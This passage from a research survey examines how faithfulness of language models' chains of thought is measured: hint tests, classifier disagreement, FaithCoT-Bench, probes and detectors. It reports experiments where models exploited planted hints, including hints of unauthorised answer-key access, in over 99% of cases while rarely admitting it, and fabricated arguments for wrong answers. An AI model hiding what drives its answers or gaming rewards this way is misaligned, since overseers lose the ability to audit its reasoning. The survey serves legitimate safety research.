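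The choice of editing method also matters more than the researchers suggest. They repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, which changes the network's weights instead of the prompt, and reported that the two sets of results agreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.91 for fact-checking. Almost all of that agreement comes from simulatability and counterfactual edits, which scored near zero both times. The correlation among the other six scores is about −0.37. The score for cutting the chain short, for example, fell from 0.752 to 0.484. For fact-checking, the editing method largely determines which of these six scores look good.

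Diagnosticity did not consistently improve with model size. On chat versions of Qwen2.5, the diagnosticity of rewording rose on the counting task, from 0.741 with 7 billion parameters to 0.936 with 72 billion, but fell on analogies, from 0.711 to 0.396.

A score can also rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one of which a separate criterion had already identified as more faithful. One of the paper's scores measures how much a model's answers shift when the chain of thought is removed, on the theory that a faithful chain should affect the answer. The two models' scores differed clearly, but the more faithful model had the smaller shift. The paper concludes that this score is unreliable on its own for deciding which model is more faithful.

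### Hints that change the answer

The biasing-features test uses a different kind of ground truth, which doesn't require editing the model's beliefs. Researchers plant a hint, and if the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. They then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In April 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported tests of two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, averaged over all types of hint. One group of hints included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. For that group, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

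The chains that left out the hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it. Both models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

Anthropic also trained Claude to rely more on its chain of thought when solving difficult maths and coding problems. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, with relative increases of 63% and 41% on two sets of questions, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one and 20% on the other.

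In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In some chains of thought, the models made up arguments for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a model sees a hint pointing to fish as a cause of cancer and writes a long argument that fish increases the risk. This experiment provides stronger evidence than the first because training planted a rule that the models followed almost every time.

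Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down what it relies on.

#### Twelve open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference (R² = 0.07).

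DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young gives three possible reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been a later version, and the judge may have accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The study therefore shows that the rate can vary greatly with the details of the test, but not which of these details matters most.

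The table gives the results for five types of hint. The second column shows how many times a model switched to the hinted answer, also given as a percentage of the 5,976 runs with each hint. The last two columns show how often two classifiers found that the chain acknowledged the hint. The first classifier looks for keywords and sends any chain without them to a panel of three language models. The second is Claude Sonnet 4.

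| Hint | Switches | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 (11%) | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 (34%) | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 (26%) | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 (47%) | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 (54%) | 88.4% | 79.4% |

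A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance, and a chain that omits the hint is then accurate. The sixth type of hint gives a rough estimate of how often this happens, because it added no text and only reordered the options so that the target came first. Models switched to the target in 186 runs, or 3%. Position probably caused some of those switches, so the true rate of chance switching is probably lower. At 3%, chance switches would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row of the table but only about 6% of those in the last, so the hint with the lowest rate of acknowledgement also has the least certain ground truth.

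Young also searched for keywords separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer that a user sees. About 87.5% of the chains contained them, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and "systematically suppress" it in their output. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because a keyword shows only that the chain mentions the hint, and a final answer much shorter than the chain will leave out most of it. In either case, someone who sees only the final answer misses what the chain said about the hint.

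### The rate depends on who is judging

The last two columns of the table give different results for the same chains of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares scoring methods across all 10,276 cases in the table. Keywords alone gave an overall rate of 74.4%, keywords with the panel gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The figure for keywords alone is doubtful, because the paper's rates for the five types of hint imply an average of about 82%. The other two figures are consistent with the paper's tables.

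The choice of classifier also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with keywords and the panel as the classifier, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

The gap was widest for the professor's opinion. In 883 of those cases, the first classifier found an acknowledgement and Claude did not, while the reverse happened twice. Typically, the model writes that the professor suggested B, that it has analysed the chemistry carefully, and that it "also" arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude does not, because the chain presents the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor's opinion as incidental.

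Young considers both readings defensible, but Claude's is closer to faithfulness here because the test includes only cases in which the model answered differently without the hint. Unless the switch was due to chance, a chain of thought that presents B as an independent conclusion is wrong about what the answer depended on, even though it mentions the professor. Claude can also be too generous, as when it counted a remark about the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of an answer key in the metadata. No human labels exist for these cases, so nobody knows how often either classifier was right.

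Young recommends that researchers apply at least two classifiers and report the range. Young also warns against comparing rates across studies, and mislabels a rate in the paper's own comparison. The paper describes the 39% for DeepSeek-R1 as the rate for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, but Anthropic reports it as the average for all its hints.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

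Even with a better classifier, it would be unclear what it means when a chain of thought leaves out the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a short text cannot list everything that influenced a network's output, so a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They also worry that developers who take the hint test too seriously will train models to mention planted hints instead of the factors that matter in real decisions.

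The researchers tested five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. In the three smaller models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not acknowledge the hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then ran the dots test and a second test on these unfaithful chains. In the second test, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and counted the chain as faithful if this changed the answer the model gave without a chain.

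Many of the chains passed, but the results varied widely. On every dataset and with every hint, more than half of the Llama 3.2 3B chains that the researchers could evaluate passed the second test. With dots, 47 of 65 Qwen3-32B chains passed in one setting with black squares, but only 1 of 659 Llama 3.3 70B chains passed with the metadata hint.

These tests show that some of the chains, or the information in them, affected the answer, but not that the chains accurately described the answer's basis. Suppose a bad postcode leads the lending model to write that the applicant's income is too low, and that text leads it to reject the applicant. If replacing the text with dots changed the decision, the chain would pass, but the applicant would still not learn that the postcode mattered. Some of the paper's examples are similar. After a hint, one chain reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical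 path that had to stay clear, which made the hinted answer seem reasonable.

#### Asking for more samples

Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is that models mention the hint more often when they have more chances. They generated 128 chains for each question, kept those that reached the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains would acknowledge the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

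Here n is the number of chains that reached the hinted answer, c is how many of them acknowledge the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, the figure barely rose for the smaller models.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the models' reasoning involves the hint even when a particular chain leaves it out. But the formula produces a rise for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If 10 of 100 chains mention it, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is about 84%. If only one does, faithful@16 is 16%, and if none does, it stays at zero. The researchers treat the large differences between the three hints' curves as evidence against occasional, random faithfulness, but differences in how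 often models mention each hint could also explain them. They concede that the measure alone can't settle the question for an individual case.

Taking more samples also doesn't give any one chain a higher token limit, so the results don't support the paper's suggestion that tight limits cause many of the omissions. Anthropic's finding that chains that didn't mention the hint were longer is evidence against that suggestion. Users also normally read one chain rather than the best of sixteen.

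#### Tracing the hint's effect through the chain

The third argument is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava split the hint's effect into a part that goes directly to the answer and a part that goes through the chain of thought. They do this by combining the question and the chain from different runs:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, chain written after the hint) − p(original question, original chain)

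Here p is the probability of the hinted answer. Suppose p is 0.10 with the original question and chain. If adding the hint to the question raises p to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.15. If keeping the original question but swapping in the chain written after the hint raises p to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. The researchers average both effects over many questions.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero in all three smaller models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint and smaller for the black squares hint. Results varied more among the larger models. In Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the chain made the hinted answer less likely.

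This is good evidence that the chains often helped produce the model's decision rather than just justifying it afterwards. But a chain may accurately describe how the model got from its written reasons to the answer while leaving out why it wrote those reasons. Such a chain can be enough for someone checking whether the argument is sound, but not for an auditor, who needs to know that a professor's opinion or a postcode led the model to make that argument.

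#### What the classifier missed

The language model that judged the chains was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 chains, but only 36% of the chains it accepted acknowledged the hint, and it found only 31% of those that did. This works out to 16 acknowledgements found by people and 14 by the judge, with only 5 in common. The judge's overall rate was therefore about right, but 11 of the 86 chains it counted as failures had acknowledged the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and found the same overall pattern.

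Leaving out the hint does not make the rest of a chain of thought false. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and an omission matters more when the missing factor decided the answer. In the hint test, the hint usually did decide it, because the same model chose differently without the hint. When a model presents B as the result of its analysis, it implies that the analysis would have led to B without the hint, and the run without the hint is evidence against that. Researchers could count chains that omit the hint separately from those in which the model claims it didn't need the hint.

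## Whether results on synthetic cases hold for ordinary models

An explanation method that works on a synthetic case may fail on an ordinary model. Researchers might train a lending model to decide by postcode and find that the method correctly reports "postcode". A bank's own model, by contrast, learned from millions of past loans and may combine dozens of facts. The test supports using the method on the bank's model only if the two models are alike in whatever makes an explanation easy or hard to get right. They differ in at least two ways. The planted rule is simpler than ordinary reasoning, and it was introduced differently, such as through brief training on one topic or an instruction in the prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* raises the same objection to tests of chains of thought, whose ground truth remains "tied to particular tasks and constructions".

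There is evidence that how a behaviour is planted matters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models given narrow training, comparing each model's internal numbers before and after on text unrelated to the training topic. An AI agent could often work out the purpose of the training from the differences. These traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training, so the paper describes them as artificially strong. A tool that finds a planted rule in such a model may be picking up a side effect of the planting. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible, provided the model still learns the intended behaviour.

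Researchers can't measure how well results on synthetic cases hold for ordinary models, because they have no ordinary cases with known answers. The nearest substitute is human judgement of ordinary chains of thought.

### How people labelled ordinary chains of thought

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) is the main collection of such judgements. The researchers put 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain of thought independently and discussed disagreements and doubtful cases. They then checked each other's labels and discarded any case they couldn't settle. The experts judged 389 of 1,183 chains unfaithful.

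Their final agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.81 and 0.97. This is agreement after discussion and the removal of unsettled cases, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree independently.

The annotators looked for eight signs of unfaithfulness. Four suggest that the model chose its answer before reasoning, such as arguing at length for one option and barely considering the others. The other four are breaks in the reasoning, such as an unexplained reversal. The most common sign was a skipped step.

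The annotators saw only the question, the chain and the answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is "unobservable" and use the visible signs as practical substitutes. But if the lending model wrote a careful argument from income, that argument would show none of the eight signs. A faithful chain might also skip a step because the model skipped that step in its internal reasoning.

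Some labels are hard to defend even as judgements of the text. In one published example, a model explained that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concluded that the word did not originally stand for any phrase. The annotators called this unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning", although the conclusion does not contradict any earlier step.

Readers in the experiment by Levy and colleagues could barely tell which sentences a model's reasoning depended on, and those with more education or experience with AI did no better. Specialists might have done better, but they would have seen the same text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left human evaluation out of *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* because people may be unable to judge whether a chain reflects a model's computation. The labels are therefore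 closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness, though they do describe ordinary chains.

Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods of detecting the chains that the annotators had called unfaithful. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's alarms that are right with the share of unfaithful chains it catches. The maximum is 100. Averaging their scores over the four sets of questions gives:

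| Method | Llama and Qwen | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges the whole chain | 72 | 52 |
| Language model judges each step | 64 | 45 |
| Mistake inserted | 52 | 38 |
| Answer tracing (follows the answer's probability) | 47 | not tested |
| Chain cut short | 45 | 37 |
| Random guessing | 40 | 25 |
| Chain reworded | 39 | 40 |
| Answer options shuffled | 38 | 30 |
| Information gain (also uses probabilities) | 38 | not tested |
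| Steps removed | 37 | 35 |
| Perplexity | 37 | not tested |

The language-model judges did best, but the benchmark's published judge prompt contains much the same definitions as the annotators' instructions, and the same three labels. The judges' scores mainly show that people and language models often agree when they read the same text with the same guidance.

Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible chains, which would explain the lower scores in the last column. But part of the drop occurs because F1 tends to be lower when there are fewer unfaithful chains to find. The score for random guessing also fell for this reason, from 40 to 25.

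### Right and wrong answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used the same labels to examine what the detection methods were detecting. They first had to work out what the labels meant, because the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, an error the maintainers have since corrected.

In the benchmark paper, 204 of the 389 unfaithful chains (52%) led to wrong answers. In the later release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 233 of 340 (69%) did. The number of unfaithful chains with right answers fell from 185 to 107 between the two versions, although the dataset grew. Such large revisions are another reason for caution about the labels.

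The study measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a random unfaithful chain a higher score than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Just knowing whether the answer was wrong gave 0.696, and no algorithmic score did better. Angdembay and colleagues therefore tested detection separately for wrong and right answers, which are the two "regimes" of the title:

| Method | Wrong answers | Right answers |
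|---|---|---|
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Change in the likely answer from step to step, reversed | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Number of steps that earlier text does not support | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Length of the chain | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.679 | 0.830 |

For wrong answers, no algorithmic score was detectably better than guessing, although a modest effect is still possible because the 95% interval for reversed step removal extends to 0.598. The judge could still separate faithful from unfaithful explanations to some extent, but much less well than for right answers. The algorithmic scores would therefore give an auditor little help in telling whether the explanation for a wrong answer is faithful.

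Step removal measures how much the answer's probability changes, on average, when researchers delete one step. If the probability is 0.9 and deleting each of three steps in turn gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.13. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain. Among chains that reached the right answer, however, those that annotators called unfaithful averaged 0.405, while those they called faithful averaged 0.230.

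Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve the problem will recover its answer after a step is deleted, while one that depends on its written argument cannot. The labels may also contribute to the disagreement, because annotators treat skipped steps as a sign of unfaithfulness. A chain that skips steps contains less repetition, so deleting one of the remaining steps may matter more. The result shows that step-removal tests and human labels disagree, but not which is closer to the truth.

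### Unfaithful reasoning made to order

Angdembay and colleagues also constructed unfaithful chains in two ways, which allowed them to test the transfer objection directly.

In the first construction, a model either solved a maths problem itself or received the correct answer with an instruction to write convincing reasoning for it. The researchers kept only correct solutions, so both kinds of text ended in the right answer. They removed the instruction, had the model read each text again, and trained a probe on the model's activations to tell the two kinds apart.

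They did this with seven models:

| Model | AUROC of the probe on new texts |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.809 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.739 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.617 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, 8B | 0.558 |

In a separate statistical test, the probes beat chance in all seven models. In five of the models, simple features of the writing style were almost useless for telling the texts apart, so the probes were probably using something else.

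The second construction used only Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. When a model got a problem wrong, the researchers asked again, adding "I think the answer is" and the correct answer. If the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, they kept the new chain and compared it with chains from problems the model had solved unaided. Probes scored 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen.

The label "unfaithful" is doubtful for many of these chains. When the researchers gave Llama the problems again without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so some of its switches may have been luck.

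The researchers then tested the probes on the human-labelled chains. These are the results for Llama, averaged over the layers of the network:

| Probe trained on | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed reasoning | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Unmentioned hints | 0.616 | 0.555 |

Only the 0.616 result was significantly better than chance. Neither construction worked for Qwen when the training problems were mathematical. When the hints came from logic questions instead, Qwen's probe did slightly better than chance on wrong answers, at 0.553, and Llama's no longer worked.

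A probe trained on synthetic cases can carry over only if the human labels correspond to something it can detect in the model. To check this, Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on the human labels. These probes clearly beat chance in two cases, wrong answers for Llama and right answers for Qwen. The instructed construction failed in both, scoring 0.431 and 0.517. The hint construction did much better in the Llama case, scoring 0.694 at its best layer, close to the label-trained probe's best of 0.709, although choosing the best layer inflates both figures.

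Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the construction easiest to control was the less valid one, and that researchers should check constructed cases against annotated data before relying on them. The first conclusion is persuasive as a warning, since a detector with an AUROC of 0.739 on constructed cases can be useless on ordinary ones, even for the same model. But the detector may have failed either because instructed reasoning is unlike ordinary unfaithful reasoning or because the annotators' labels don't track unfaithfulness. Checking against labels based on reading can't show which explanation is right.

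### When the test data change

Detectors can also fail to carry over from one set of constructed cases to another. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, trained six detectors and tested them on new subjects, new models and a new language. They started with 750 questions on maths, common sense and other reasoning, and varied the conditions to produce 14,996 chains. The labels came largely from the construction, for instance from adding a decisive cue that the chain doesn't mention. One of the detectors was their own, also called SIFT, which follows how a model's internal numbers change over the course of a chain. The figures are AUROC:

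| Detector | Same kind of data | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to edited chains | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mentions of the cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Probe of internal numbers | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Combined features of each chain | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

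Every detector got worse on every kind of new data. The one that did best on familiar data, at 0.85, fell to 0.61 on new subjects, where it came last. So a ranking of detectors on one planted test may not hold even on another planted test. SIFT's performance dropped the least, but it gave no verdict on 51% of chains.

The paper's explanation of the instability is less reliable. The paper attributes over 80% of it to random variation in training the detectors, and calls this a bigger obstacle than the change of data. Its figures support this only for the attention-based detector, where random variation accounts for 0.232 of a total of 0.282. For the other five detectors, the share is 27 to 30%, so most of their instability comes from the changed data.

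The comparison in SIFT's favour also relies on a score higher than the paper's definition allows. The overall score multiplies a measure of reliability, which cannot exceed 1, by the share of chains on which the detector gives a verdict. SIFT gives a verdict on 49%, so it can score at most 0.49, but the paper reports 0.72. Even on the published figures, SIFT only slightly beats the average of four copies of a simpler detector, which scores 0.71.

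### Training for one score and measuring another

Sun and colleagues, whose paper is also chapter 6 of the Copenhagen thesis, trained models to do well on a single faithfulness score to test whether a good result on one score can stand in for good results on others. They generated several chains for each question, then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. If the scores all measured the same quality, improving one should improve the rest.

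Researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on science and logic questions. The scores included those from the four tests that alter the chain of thought, from CC-SHAP, and from the test that makes a model forget a step of its reasoning.

Training on one of the four chain-altering scores improved another of the four in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no systematic effect, about 36 of each 72 would improve. Training on these scores also improved the forgetting score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the forgetting score improved the other scores in 47 of 55.

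The scores therefore have something in common, but some also conflict. Training models to respond to inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This may be because only the rewording test gives a better score when the answer stays the same.

The scores may agree because of something other than faithfulness. Accuracy on the science questions also rose after training, by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points, and several of these scores are known to depend on how well a model can solve the problem. In one example, Qwen originally chose "a spa trip" as good for health while writing that its main benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it connected the trip with rest, which the question had said was healthy. The new chain fits the answer better, but that doesn't show that Qwen chose the answer this way. Sun and colleagues say they measured agreement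 between the scores and did not verify that any of them is valid.

### Is failure more informative than success?

A common reply to the objection that synthetic results may not hold for ordinary models is that failure on a synthetic test still counts against a method. A method that can't explain a simple, known rule is unlikely to explain a complicated, unknown one. Success is weaker evidence, because ordinary models may be harder to explain.

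Suppose, for example, that 100 of 200 explanation methods work on ordinary models, and that 95 of those 100 pass a simple planted test, as do 60 of the 100 that don't work. Of the 45 methods that fail, 40 don't work, so failing raises the probability that a method doesn't work from 50% to 89%. Of the 155 that pass, 95 work, so passing raises the probability that a method works from 50% to only 61%.

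This asymmetry depends on nearly all the good methods passing. If the test were so strange that only 60 of the 100 good methods passed, the failures would be 40 good methods and 40 bad ones, and failing would not help distinguish good methods from bad. The reply therefore holds only when the planted case is easier than the ordinary one in the ways that matter to the method, and a rule that is simple to state can still be hard for a particular method to find.

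A failure can be uninformative because the test puts the model in conditions that don't occur in ordinary use, like the photograph of a bird with its body blanked out. The Copenhagen thesis notes that deleting words can also produce unfamiliar inputs, or remove context the model needs. An explanation that was right about ordinary inputs could then fail the test.

The way researchers plant a rule can also make a method's failure misleading. If they write the postcode rule in the prompt, a method that looks for changes in the network's weights will find nothing, because there are none. That failure doesn't show whether the method can find rules learned in training. If researchers instead edit the model and the edit doesn't make it use the rule, the method fails only because there is no rule in use to find.

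The instructed chains of Angdembay and colleagues have a related weakness. The model had an instruction in its prompt when it wrote them, but the probe examined the model as it read the text without that instruction. If the probe failed, unfaithful reasoning could still leave a trace while the model is writing.

Controls can help identify these cases. A 2026 study cited in the thesis checked the forgetting test by making models forget irrelevant or shuffled text. Forgetting this text also changed the scores substantially, so a changed answer in that test may reflect damage from the procedure rather than the loss of a reasoning step.

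Success that extends beyond what researchers planted is better evidence about ordinary models than another success on planted cases. After Plunkett and colleagues trained models to accurately report randomly chosen preferences planted in them, the models also reported their existing preferences more accurately. However, the ground truth for those existing preferences was only an estimate based on the models' choices.
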